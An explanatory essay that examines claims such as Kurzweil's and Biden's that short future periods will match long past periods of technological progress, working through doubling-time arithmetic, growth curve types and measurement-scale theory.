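# Comparing rates of technological progress across decades: equal-progress claims and the limits of doubling times

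## Claims of equal progress and the terms they use

In 2000 the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil forecast that the next twenty years would bring as much progress as the entire twentieth century. This is an equal-progress claim, a statement that two periods, usually of different lengths, contain the same amount of technological progress. Futurists, company heads and presidents make such claims, often supporting them with a doubling time, which is the time a quantity takes to double. Long-range forecasts, including those about artificial intelligence (AI), depend on equal-progress claims. If an engineer in 2000 thought a machine needed another hundred years of work at the twentieth century's average pace, Kurzweil's forecast implied that it would be finished in 2020, a date that is meaningful only if the forecast itself has a clear meaning.

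The forecast appears in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), a discussion printed in the American quarterly Partisan Review. Kurzweil argued there that the pace of change is itself rising, and that a change of method that took forty years in the past might take only six in future. These numbers roughly fit the forecast, since a century at forty years per change holds two and a half changes, and twenty years at six years per change holds a little over three. In other work, he described the rate of such changes as doubling every decade. But the totals depend on what counts as one change of method, and two historians who use different rules will get different results.

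On 20 June 2023, President Biden made a similar claim, telling a meeting on AI in San Francisco to expect more technological change in the next ten years than in the last fifty (*Remarks by President Biden on Seizing the Opportunities*, 2023). A month later, he added "or even in the next few years" (*Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). By 30 October, he had shortened the period to "maybe the next 5 years" and said "that's a fact" (*Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment*, 2023).

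Fitting fifty years of change into ten requires an average rate five times the old one, as does Kurzweil's hundred years in twenty. Fitting fifty years into five requires ten times the old rate, so the speed-up Biden claimed doubled between June and October. Some technology executives go further. According to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*, OpenAI's chief executive said in December 2026 that AI could make one year of science rival 100 to 1,000 years.

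### Why a list of inventions does not settle it

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, disputed Biden's prediction in a rebuttal that ITIF also published in October as *Biden Prediction of More Technological Progress in the Next 10 Years* (2023). The Center listed inventions from the mobile phone in 1973 to GPT-4 in 2023 in a table and argued that matching half a century of such breakthroughs in ten years is impossible.

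The table has 51 rows, one for each year, so it cannot measure how fast technology progressed. Picking one invention a year gives ten per decade, even in a decade when progress was five times as fast as before.

The rows also differ enormously in importance. The World Wide Web takes up one row, the same as a card reader that plugs into a phone. The Center also counted some closely related technologies separately, listing websites (1991) and the Mosaic browser (1993) in addition to the web itself (1989), and DVD players (1997) in addition to DVDs (1995). Someone who wanted to support Biden's claim could split the AI systems of 2023 just as finely and fill fifty rows from that year alone.

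Inventions are also hard to assign to a decade. The Center noted that an engineer made the first mobile call in New York in 1973, that the phones went on sale a decade later, and that it took until 2016 for more American adults to live in homes with mobile phones than in homes with landlines. The mobile phone could therefore count as progress of the 1970s, the 1980s or the 2010s. A list that dates inventions by first demonstration will always make the latest years look less productive, because nobody yet knows which of last year's demonstrations will matter. Memory has the opposite effect. ITIF's *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?* points out that people remember recent novelties more easily and forget how exciting the audio cassette and the computer mouse were in the 1960s.

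The Center's better argument was that innovation gets harder. Kodak's 1975 digital camera was simple compared with the camera in a present-day phone, and each further improvement needs more specialised knowledge and more money. Unlike the table, this argument bears on Biden's claim, and researchers can test it against data on research effort.

### The parts of a claim

To make an equal-progress claim definite, a speaker has to specify a measure, a scale, two periods and a baseline. Kurzweil and Biden specified the periods. Kurzweil's were 1900 to 2000 and 2000 to 2020.

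Different measures of technology give different rates of progress. ITIF compared several and found that computer processing power was growing exponentially while patents were growing much more slowly. Energy use tends to grow exponentially at first and then fall below that trend. Each is a flawed measure of technology as a whole. For instance, companies file patents for defensive reasons, and a trip that burns more fuel than a fast train does not necessarily use more advanced technology.

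The baseline is what the speaker counts from. "A hundred years of progress" can mean the progress of an actual hundred years, including the slow early decades, or a hundred years of progress at the pace of the speaker's own day. If the pace has been rising, the second amount is larger, perhaps much larger. Kurzweil used the first meaning, since he named the twentieth century. A promise of "a century of progress" that doesn't name the century could mean either. A recent example is the Open Magazine headline *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*

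### Level and rate

The level of technology is how advanced it is at a given date, and the rate of progress is how much that level rises per year. The amount of progress in a period is the difference between the levels at its start and end. A claim that two periods of different length saw equal progress therefore implies that the average rate changed.

The word "growth" causes confusion because people state growth rates both as amounts and as percentages. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, by the computer scientist Ed Felten, illustrates this with a bank account that pays 1 percent a year. A £100 deposit earns £1 in the first year. After about seventy years, the balance has doubled and the bank adds £2 a year. Growth has sped up in pounds but stayed the same in percent. Later in the same symposium, Kurzweil (2000) made a stronger claim about the economy, saying that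 over seventy-five years it had grown and its rate of growth had slowly grown too.

In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange with the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, Kurzweil also attributed forecasters' mistakes to an "intuitive linear" view, in which people adapt to the current pace of change and assume it will continue. Such a forecaster may know the present level of technology and still be far off, because they assume the wrong rate of progress.

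### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Measurement scales differ in how much information their numbers convey. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) provides the standard classification, which sorts scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing that information. S. S. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, was responding to a British committee that had argued for seven years over whether human sensation can be measured.

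An ordinal scale gives only the order of items, not the size of the gaps between them. In a race, first place may beat second by a hundredth of a second, while second beats third by half a minute. Any other numbers could replace the places if they kept the same order. *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) notes that opinion surveys have the same weakness, since nobody knows whether "strongly agree" is as far from "agree" as "agree" is from "neutral".

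On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but the zero point is a convention, so ratios of temperatures are meaningless. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, and the first number is no longer double the second. The only changes an interval scale allows are multiplying all its numbers by a positive constant and adding a constant.

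A ratio scale also has a true zero. Its values can be rescaled only by multiplying them all by the same positive number, as when converting metres to inches. A four-metre plank is therefore twice as long as a two-metre plank in either unit. Stevens observed that calendar dates form an interval scale while lengths of time form a ratio scale, so a century is five times as long as twenty years.

The problem with Kurzweil's forecast is therefore its measure of progress, not its measure of time. Most people would rank the World Wide Web above the foldable smartphone, but a ranking is ordinal, and ordinal numbers can't be added to give an amount of progress. Saying that two periods brought equal gains requires at least an interval scale, and saying that both multiplied the level by the same factor requires a ratio scale. The two comparisons can disagree. If a quantity rises from 1 to 10 in a century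 and from 10 to 19 in the next twenty years, both gains are 9, but the quantity grows tenfold in the first period and less than twofold in the second.

### Five kinds of growth

After choosing a measure and a scale, the next step is to specify the shape of the curve. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009), a survey of mathematical models of runaway technological growth, discusses a rule that covers several cases: *x′ = g·x^φ*, where *x* is the level, *x′* is its rate of change, *g* is a constant, and the exponent φ sets how strongly the existing level affects further progress.

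When φ = 0, the level doesn't affect growth, so growth is linear, adding the same amount every year. When φ = 1, growth is exponential, with a constant annual percentage rate and a constant doubling time. The doubling time equals the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the growth rate, which gives Felten's seventy years at 1 percent and about 23 years at 3 percent. When φ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The percentage rate rises with the level, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. When φ = 2, the curve is *x = C/(T − t)*, where *T* is that date.

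Double exponential growth lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Its percentage rate grows exponentially, but its level stays finite at every date. Double exponential and hyperbolic growth are both superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate rises and doubling times shrink. Sandberg shows that *x′ = (1 + log x)·x* gives a double exponential, and that squaring the logarithm is enough to make *x* infinite at a finite date.

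Logistic growth follows *x′ = r(K − x)·x*, where *r* is a constant and *K* is a ceiling. Growth is almost exponential while *x* is far below *K*, then slows as it nears *K*, producing an S-shaped curve.

In the table all five curves start at 1 and reach 1.25 after one step, which could be a year or a decade.

| Growth | Example | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
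| Linear | 1 + 0.25*t* | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 6 |
| Exponential | 1.25^*t* | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.95 | 2.44 | 3.05 | 87 |
| Double exponential | 1.25^(5(1.2^*t* − 1)) | 1.25 | 1.63 | 2.25 | 3.31 | 5.26 | about 10^18 |
| Hyperbolic | 5/(5 − *t*) | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 5.00 | infinite | none |
| Logistic, ceiling 10 | 10/(1 + 9(7/9)^*t*) | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.91 | 2.33 | 2.81 | 9.4 |

The exponential and logistic values differ by about 1% at step 2, less than the error in most historical data, but by a factor of nine at step 20. A good fit to the early part of a record is therefore weak evidence of the curve's later course. On the exponential row, the step from 4 to 5 adds more (0.61) than the first two steps together (0.56). A short late period can therefore match a longer early one when progress is measured by difference, which is impossible on the linear row.

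In his opening remarks, Kurzweil (2000) mentioned the long debate over whether exponential growth in a technology must level off into an S-curve. His answer, in Sandberg's summary, was that each method does run out, but a new one then takes over and continues the exponential growth. In his model, knowledge and the speed of technology increase each other, which produces exponential growth. Computing resources also grow exponentially on their own, which makes the growth double exponential. Sandberg saw no clear reason why computing resources should grow on their own. If growing knowledge also increased them, the same equations would reach infinity at a finite date. The feedback between knowledge and technology therefore does not, by itself, determine which curve progress follows.

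### Faster or slower than before?

Experts disagree about whether technological progress is speeding up or slowing down, and Block (2022) describes the two camps in *Technology and Productivity*. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argued in 2014 that robotics and AI were advancing so fast that society needed deep reforms or might face mass unemployment. The economists Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen hold that progress has slowed since about 1970 because earlier generations had already made the easy discoveries. Block attributes much of the disagreement to one indicator, total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital), which he considers a poor guide to technological progress.

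The camps still disagree about AI. In Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), Gordon called its effects minor compared with the change from horses to trucks and from trains to airplanes. In *Import AI 477* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, took the opposite view. He told economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok to expect rapid change, and wrote that the early stages of the singularity, the supposed point at which technology changes too fast for anyone to foresee the results, had evidently begun. Economists also disagree about what the same statistics show. According to Fortune (2026), Brynjolfsson saw an AI take-off in the American productivity figures, while Torsten Slok saw no sign of one.

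Gordon and Brynjolfsson have turned their disagreement into a bet that statistics can settle. McAfee's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* gives the terms. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in American private business outside farming averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. The measure, scale and period are explicit, but how large an increase 1.8 percent would be depends on the baseline. Gordon put growth in the 2010s at 1.1 percent, which would make it an increase of more than 60 percent. Syverson (2026) puts growth in output per hour across the whole economy in that decade at about 1.5 percent, which would make it an increase of only about a fifth.

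Since mid-2022 the figure has been about 2.2 percent, well below the nearly 3 percent seen from 1995 to 2004. Syverson thinks AI may be contributing by now but doubts that it started the rise, which began while spending on AI was still small relative to the economy.

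## What a doubling time implies

If amounts of progress can be measured on a scale and added up, a doubling time implies definite totals, which may be very large. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the "paradigm-shift rate", his term for the overall rate of technical progress, was doubling roughly every decade. This rate is pictured as the number of fundamental changes of method per unit of time. He concluded that the twenty-first century would contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the then-current pace, and that the twentieth had contained only about 25.

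### Kurzweil's reasons

Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution and thinks both speed up through positive feedback, because each stage supplies the tools for making the next. *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), a reissued set of his essays, gives the example of computer design. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now they use computers to work out many of the details.

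Money provides a second feedback loop, because people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, contrasted the handful of computer projects of the 1940s with an industry that by 2005 took in more than a trillion dollars a year. He expected the percentage growth rate itself to rise because of this feedback loop.

Kurzweil's argument also depends on new methods, which he calls paradigms, replacing exhausted ones. As a paradigm such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip nears its limits, research money moves to possible replacements. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, around 1960, transistors already had a niche in portable radios. Kurzweil counted five paradigms in computing, starting with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census, and expected three-dimensional circuits to be the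 sixth.

These are reasons to expect acceleration, but neither they nor his equations explain why the doubling time should be ten years. In the simplest version, the feedback between knowledge *W* and computing power gives *W′ = c₁c₂W*, which means exponential growth at the rate *c₁c₂*, whatever the constants are. According to Sandberg, the ten-year figure came from Kurzweil replotting a list of historical turning points.

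### Adding up the progress

Take the rate of progress in 2000 as the unit, so that one calendar year at that rate yields one year of progress. If the rate doubles every decade, it is 2^(*t*/10) after *t* years. The progress made over the next *T* years is the area under that curve:

*P(T)* = ∫₀ᵀ 2^(*t*/10) d*t* = (10/ln 2)(2^(*T*/10) − 1)

The constant 10/ln 2 is about 14.43. Ten doublings in a century multiply the rate by 1,024, so the twenty-first century contains 14.43 × 1,023, or about 14,800 years of progress at the 2000 rate. The rate halves with each decade before 2000, so the twentieth century contains 14.43 × (1 − 1/1,024), or about 14.4 years.

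The formula can also give the calendar time needed for a given amount of progress. Kurzweil described a Nobel laureate who had dismissed worries about self-replicating nanomachines because they were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed with that estimate at the current rate of progress, but thought that the rate would not stay the same. Setting *P(T)* to 100 gives 2^(*T*/10) = 7.93 and a *T* of about 30 calendar years. Repeating the twentieth century's progress, which equals 14.4 years at the current rate, takes ten calendar years.

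Kurzweil's forecast of 2000 was therefore much more cautious than his model. He predicted that the world would match the twentieth century's progress in twenty years, but his formula yields 43 years of progress at the 2000 rate in that time, three times the amount required. A doubling time of 20.5 years, both before and after 2000, would have been enough. Even if the rate had doubled every ten years until 2000, it wouldn't have needed to rise afterward, since twenty years of progress at the 2000 rate is more than the 14.4 required. The forecast coming true would therefore be little evidence for a ten-year doubling time.

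### Kurzweil's own figures

Kurzweil's totals differ from these. In 2001 he put the twentieth century at 25 years of progress and the twenty-first at 20,000, and he said "a century of progress" would take 25 calendar years. He lowered the twentieth-century figure to 20 in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), another Partisan Review discussion, and used 20 again in his 2005 book. The anniversary essays contain both the 25 and the 20 figures for the twentieth century.

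A possible explanation is his further claim that the acceleration is itself accelerating, so that doubling times shrink. He gave no number for this in the case of the paradigm-shift rate, but the mathematical part of the 2001 essay has one for computing. He fitted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy with this formula:

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Here the percentage growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century. If the doubling time of the paradigm-shift rate shrinks by the same factor and was ten years in 2000, it would have been 34 years in 1900 and would be about three years in 2100. The table compares the results.

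| | Constant ten-year doubling | Shrinking doubling time | Each decade at its closing rate | Kurzweil's figure in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in 1900–2000 (years at the 2000 rate) | 14.4 | 17.7 | 20.0 | 25 |
| Progress in 2000–2100 (years at the 2000 rate) | 14,800 | 3.6 million | 20,460 | 20,000 |
| Calendar years needed for a century of progress | 29.9 | 27.6 | 25.0 | 25 |

A shrinking doubling time brings the first and third figures somewhat closer to Kurzweil's but makes the second 180 times too large. Faster shrinkage could raise the figure for the past century to 25 years, but would push the figure for the next century even further above 20,000. His figures therefore can't come from doubling times that shrink in this way.

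A simple shortcut fits Kurzweil's figures much better: applying each decade's closing rate to the whole decade. The first decade after 2000 then yields 20 years of progress and the second 40. The third yields 8 years of progress per calendar year, so the total reaches 100 after exactly 25 calendar years. The twenty-first century comes to 20,460 years of progress and the twentieth to 20, the figure Kurzweil used from 2002. He probably calculated in roughly this way, which overstates the totals by about 39 percent because the rate is below its closing value for almost all of each decade. The 25 years of progress he originally gave for the twentieth century remain unexplained.

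The error hardly matters to his argument, since 30 years instead of 25 would not have reassured the Nobel laureate's critics. The meaning of "rate" matters more. TCS Daily (2005) applied the ten-year doubling to the percentage growth of productivity, starting from 3.5 percent a year in the decade to 2005. Growth would then be 7 percent a year in the next decade and 14 percent in the one after, and an average income of $35,000 would exceed $250,000 by 2025. On this reading, growth is superexponential from the start. American productivity growth instead fell, to about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s by Syverson's figure.

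### Felten's objection

In CITP's *How Much Progress?*, Ed Felten calculated that the 20,000-year figure implies growth of about 7 percent a year, or a doubling every ten years. At that rate, humanity would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as between 1,000,000 BC and 1992. Felten admitted that the figure had sounded plausible to him at first, but he thought no reasonable definition of human progress could allow this result.

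His arithmetic is right, and it holds for every decade on the curve. If one decade brings one unit of progress, the decade before it brought half a unit, the one before that a quarter, and so on, and these fractions add up to one. All progress up to 1900, including farming, writing, printing, the steam engine and the telephone, comes to 14.43/1,024 years of progress at the 2000 rate, or about five days.

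Such a result is ordinary for some measures. While the number of computers on the internet was doubling every year, each year added as many as all earlier years combined. Felten's objection applies to progress as a whole, which Kurzweil claimed to measure.

Kurzweil's supporters have sometimes misinterpreted the totals. Long Now's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a summary of one of his talks, equates the changes of the next 90 years with those of the last 10,000 years, and the changes of the next 100 with those of the last 20,000. These figures make sense only as years of progress at today's rate. If the rate of progress had always doubled every ten years, the last 10,000 years would amount to 14.4 years of progress at today's rate, and the next decade would match that.

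A shrinking doubling time removes Felten's equality but produces another strange result. If doublings took longer in the past, the early rate was higher than Felten's calculation assumes, and the past contains more progress. With the shrinkage from the computing formula, the last million years come to about 3,500 years of progress, compared with about seven for the 1990s. Far enough back, doublings take so long that the rate stays near 1/288 of its level in 2000. Because prehistory lasted so long, about 98 percent of all progress before 2000 would have happened before anyone farmed.

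Kurzweil's own description of history suggests a more moderate answer. In his 2001 essay, he writes that a paradigm shift took a century or two around AD 1000 and only a few years by 2000. If those times were 150 years and 5 years, the rate of progress rose thirtyfold, which is about five doublings, or one every 200 years. A constant ten-year doubling time would have produced a hundred doublings. On these rough numbers, the last thousand years brought at least 33 years' worth of progress at the 2000 rate, so Felten's equality fails for any recent decade.

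Kurzweil can avoid the objection by accepting that the ten-year doubling time is recent. He would then have to give up his total for the twentieth century, which assumes the same doubling time throughout. He would also need a separate argument that it will hold for the next hundred years, because it would have only a short record.

### Why the curve has no knee

Kurzweil often said that technology had reached the "knee of the curve", the point where exponential growth becomes noticeable and then explosive. He told the Partisan Review audience in 2002 that many fields were then reaching it, and he marked it on a graph in his 2005 book.

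An exponential curve has no particular point at which growth takes off. The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) explains that the apparent bend moves whenever someone redraws the graph at a different scale, and that it always appears near the right-hand edge, so viewers think they have just passed it. If a quantity doubles every 10 years, 2^((*t* + *s*)/10) equals 2^(*s*/10) × 2^(*t*/10). Moving *s* years along the curve therefore multiplies every value by a constant, and relabelling the vertical axis undoes that.

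For example, a square graph could show a hundred years of ten-year doublings, with the last value at the top. If the knee is defined as the point where the curve reaches 45 degrees, it falls 28 years before the right-hand edge. That puts it in 1872 on a graph that ends in 1900, in 1972 on one that ends in 2000, and in 2072 on one that ends in 2100. Redrawing only the last fifty years of the second graph as a square moves the knee to 1982, although the data for those years are the same.

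A person could therefore claim in any year that the turning point had arrived. The writer Kevin Kelly, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, imagined Benjamin Franklin plotting the trend in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was happening then. Kelly reposted the essay twenty years after writing it because he thought people were still making the same mistake.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, conceded that mathematically an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but argued that its effects differ along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three more doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and this changed the world.

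This is a good defence of the idea that some dates matter more than others. But the later doublings were important because of the network's size relative to the number of people who might use it, which a doubling time does not measure. To claim that technology as a whole is at such a threshold, Kurzweil would have to name the level at which it becomes transformative and show that the world is close to it.

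Whether progress seems to accelerate also depends on the choice of axis. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so a constant doubling time gives a straight line that rises by the same amount every decade. If the level of technology is all the progress made so far, and it doubles every decade, then it rose 1,024-fold (ten doublings) in the twentieth century and fourfold (two doublings) from 2000 to 2020. By ratio, those twenty years brought a fifth as much progress as the century before, but by difference they brought about three times as much. The twenty-first century as a whole gets the same amount of progress as the twentieth by ratio, and 1,024 times as much by difference. Which comparison is right depends on what kind of scale progress has.

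### Bess's objection

In his 2005 book Kurzweil wrote that the twentieth century's achievements equalled about twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that the same amount of progress would next take fourteen years, then only seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, continued the sequence to 3.5 years, 1.75 years, and so on. After fifteen steps and about 27 years, as much technological change as in the whole twentieth century would take roughly eight hours. Bess considered this absurd and concluded that one can't extend an exponential trend indefinitely.

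The sequence is hyperbolic, however, not exponential. If each block of twenty years' progress takes half as long as the last, the times add up to 28 years, the rate follows *C/(T − t)*, and progress becomes infinite in 2028. With a constant ten-year doubling, successive blocks take 12.6, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They keep getting shorter, but they don't halve each time, and their sum has no limit. Kurzweil's fourteen and seven are rough versions of the first two, but Bess, not Kurzweil, assumed that the halving would continue. Sandberg reports that Kurzweil had tentatively ruled out hyperbolic growth, along with anything else faster than a double exponential, because he found infinite information implausible.

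Correcting the sequence only postpones the problem. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, twenty years' worth of progress would take eight hours in about 2144. If the doubling time shrinks as it does in Kurzweil's computing formula, that point would come in about 2083.

Bess compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles rapidly until it uses up its fuel or blows it apart. Kurzweil again relies on new paradigms, and thinks physical limits on computation will not matter this century. But new paradigms would have to arrive faster and faster. If a paradigm change took three years in 2000, it would take about one day in 2100. Kurzweil accepts that unaided humans could not keep up, and expects machines more intelligent than people to continue the trend.

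## When two amounts of progress can be called equal

Kurzweil's totals assume an interval scale, and nobody has shown that technology as a whole has one. People can usually agree on an order, for example that technology was more advanced in 1950 than in 1900.

### What an order can establish

Suppose a historian can rank the state of technology at five dates but knows nothing else about it. Each row of this table assigns numbers to the five dates that fit the ranking.

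| | 1920 | 1940 | 1960 | 1980 | 2000 | Apparent pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Steady |
| Doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Accelerating |
| Shrinking steps | 1 | 9 | 13 | 15 | 16 | Slowing |

All three rows represent the historian's knowledge equally well. In general, if *x(t)* is a continuous rising series and *g(t)* is any other rising curve, the function *f(u) = g(x⁻¹(u))* turns the first into the second without changing the order of any two states. The statement "progress is accelerating" is therefore true on some of the permitted scales and false on others. Luce and Narens (1981), in *Axiomatic Measurement Theory*, call ordinal scales "far too weak to be useful for measurement" because rescaling does not preserve rates of change.

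As Larroulet Philippi puts it, a claim follows from measurements only if it stays true under every transformation the scale allows. On a scale that only ranks dates by their technology, "Technology in 2000 was ahead of technology in 1900" meets this test. So does the claim that 1900–2000 brought more progress than 1950–2000, because the first period contains the second, provided there was some progress between 1900 and 1950. Claims about equal gaps, doublings and percentage growth all fail the test. Kurzweil's two periods don't overlap, so a ranking of dates can't show which brought more progress.

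Averaging many ratings doesn't help much. Larroulet Philippi gives an example from the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Three minerals rated 2, 3 and 4 have the same average as three rated 3. Replacing each rating *x* with 2^*x* keeps the order, but the averages become 9.3 and 8. Suppose a panel graded thirty technologies from 1 to 5 in 2000 and again in 2020. The later average would be higher on every scale that keeps the order only if the share of technologies at or below each grade was no larger in 2020 than in 2000, and was smaller for at least one grade. Even then, the panel would have shown that 2020 was ahead, but not by how much.

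### Putting the gaps in order

An interval scale requires comparing the gaps between states as well as the states themselves. Economists faced the same problem with preferences. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, proposed an experiment with six household appliances of similar price. A housewife who owns none of them receives two at random, say a toaster and a floor waxer. She may then trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows which trade she considers the bigger improvement without requiring her to state a number.

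Suppes and Winet proved that if such choices obey eleven axioms, there are numbers that reproduce both the order of the items and the order of the gaps between them. Any two sets of numbers that do this differ only in unit and zero point, so they form an interval scale. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky treated the theory of difference measurement in full in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971).

Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, single out one key axiom, that larger parts must make a larger whole. Suppose a judge thinks that 1900–1950 brought at least as much progress as 2000–2010, and that 1950–2000 brought at least as much as 2010–2020. The judge must then accept that 1900–2000 brought at least as much as 2000–2020. If the judge instead thinks 2000–2020 brought more, no set of numbers can represent these judgements.

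Another axiom requires a midpoint between any two items. For technology, this means that a judge can name the year that divides a century's progress in half. Suppose a judge picks 1960 for the twentieth century and considers the progress of 2000–2020 equal to that of 1960–2000. If 1900 is 0 and 2000 is 100, then 1960 is 50 and 2020 is 150. Under any choice of unit and zero point, 2000–2020 brought half as much progress as the twentieth century, so for this judge Kurzweil's forecast is definitely false.

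A second judge could be just as consistent and put the midpoint in 1930, because the axioms give each judge a scale but don't require different judges' scales to agree. With only a handful of dates, the numbers on each scale are also approximate. Suppes and Winet acknowledged that six appliances were too few to satisfy their axioms and that more items would give a closer approximation.

They also suggested comparing gaps by what a person would pay to replace one item with another. This assumes only that people pay more for a bigger improvement, not that twice the payment means twice the improvement. To apply the method to technology, one could ask people what they would pay to have the technology of 2020 instead of that of 2000. But their answers would measure what the technology is worth to them, which may differ from how advanced it is.

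### Michell's challenge

Because judges can violate the axioms, whether progress comes in amounts at all is an empirical question. The psychologist Joel Michell thinks his own field has avoided the same question about the attributes it studies for a century. *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) distinguishes the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from the instrumental task of building procedures to measure it. *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008) argues that specialists in mental testing took up the second task without completing the first. Michell partly blames Stevens, who defined measurement as assigning numerals by rule. Under that definition, any scoring procedure counts as measurement, even if the attribute is not quantitative.

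Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) replied in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* that the charge largely does not apply to item response theory. These models treat the chance of a correct answer as a function of a person's ability and the question's difficulty. When researchers check the models against data, they indirectly test whether ability is a quantity. Michell answered that test makers usually discard questions that fit badly, and that with enough effort someone can assemble questions to fit any model, so a good fit achieved that way is little evidence about ability.

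Anyone who builds an index of progress could make the same mistake. A researcher who includes only the technologies that improved exponentially will find that progress is exponential. Michell says researchers can easily avoid the charge of bad science by admitting that the quantity is an assumption that still needs testing, but equal-progress claims rarely include that admission.

### How temperature got equal steps

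Temperature also began as an order, from cold to hot, and scientists did eventually find equal steps in it. By the eighteenth century, thermometer makers were using the freezing and boiling points of water as fixed points and marking equal divisions between them. But liquids expand differently, so thermometers that agreed at both ends disagreed in the middle. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, gives these readings:

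| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The upper half of the range is equal to the lower half on the mercury scale, but nearly three times as large on the water scale. To choose between the scales, scientists had to know which liquid expands evenly with temperature, but finding that out seemed to require a thermometer they could already trust.

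The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature of the mixture. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees on a scale of 80, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2, so he favoured mercury. His calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which John Dalton disputed.

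In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test, requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. According to NYU, mercury thermometers made from two kinds of glass differed by 6.5 degrees at about 350 degrees, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees. Granados Mateo (2026) points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that this showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals but did not prove it right. Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration, in which scientists start with an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then correct the original.

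Even Lord Kelvin's absolute scale, which doesn't depend on any particular substance, may not have settled whether two steps in temperature can be called equal. In *Does Temperature have a Metric Structure?*, Skow (2011) shows that replacing each Kelvin temperature *T* with −1/*T* keeps the order and changes the relative size of the gaps, yet works just as well for defining entropy. He argues that the only strong reason to believe in equal steps came later, when statistical mechanics defined temperature in terms of energy and entropy, which are themselves quantities.

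Measuring technological progress today is like measuring temperature when mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed, except that measures of progress, such as computing power and patent counts, disagree far more. Researchers could adapt Regnault's test, which checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, by having two historians compile lists of inventions under the same rules and checking whether both lists give the same ratio between two periods. Matching ratios would show only that the method is consistent. No accepted theory yet defines the level of technology in terms of better-understood quantities, as statistical mechanics did for temperature.

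One response is to treat the choice of measure as a convention. The physicist Ernst Mach held that until scientists choose a standard fluid, there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly. One weakness of this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that scientists chose and replaced their standards on empirical grounds. Researchers could choose and replace measures of progress the same way, but only if the measures started to converge.

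### Why one technology has several doubling times

Even on a ratio scale, the doubling time depends on which quantity engineers use to describe an improvement. Suppose the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip doubles every two years. On a flat chip, this density is proportional to 1/*L*², where *L* is the length of a transistor's features. If density grows as 2^(*t*/2), then *L* shrinks as 2^(−*t*/4), so the feature length on the same chips halves every four years.

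| | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years | Change in first decade | Change in second decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 1 | 32 | 1,024 | 31 | 992 |
| Feature length | 32 | 5.7 | 1 | 26.3 | 4.7 |
| Doublings of density so far | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The second decade brought 32 times as much progress as the first when measured by the difference in density, less than a fifth as much when measured by the difference in length, and the same amount when measured by the number of doublings.

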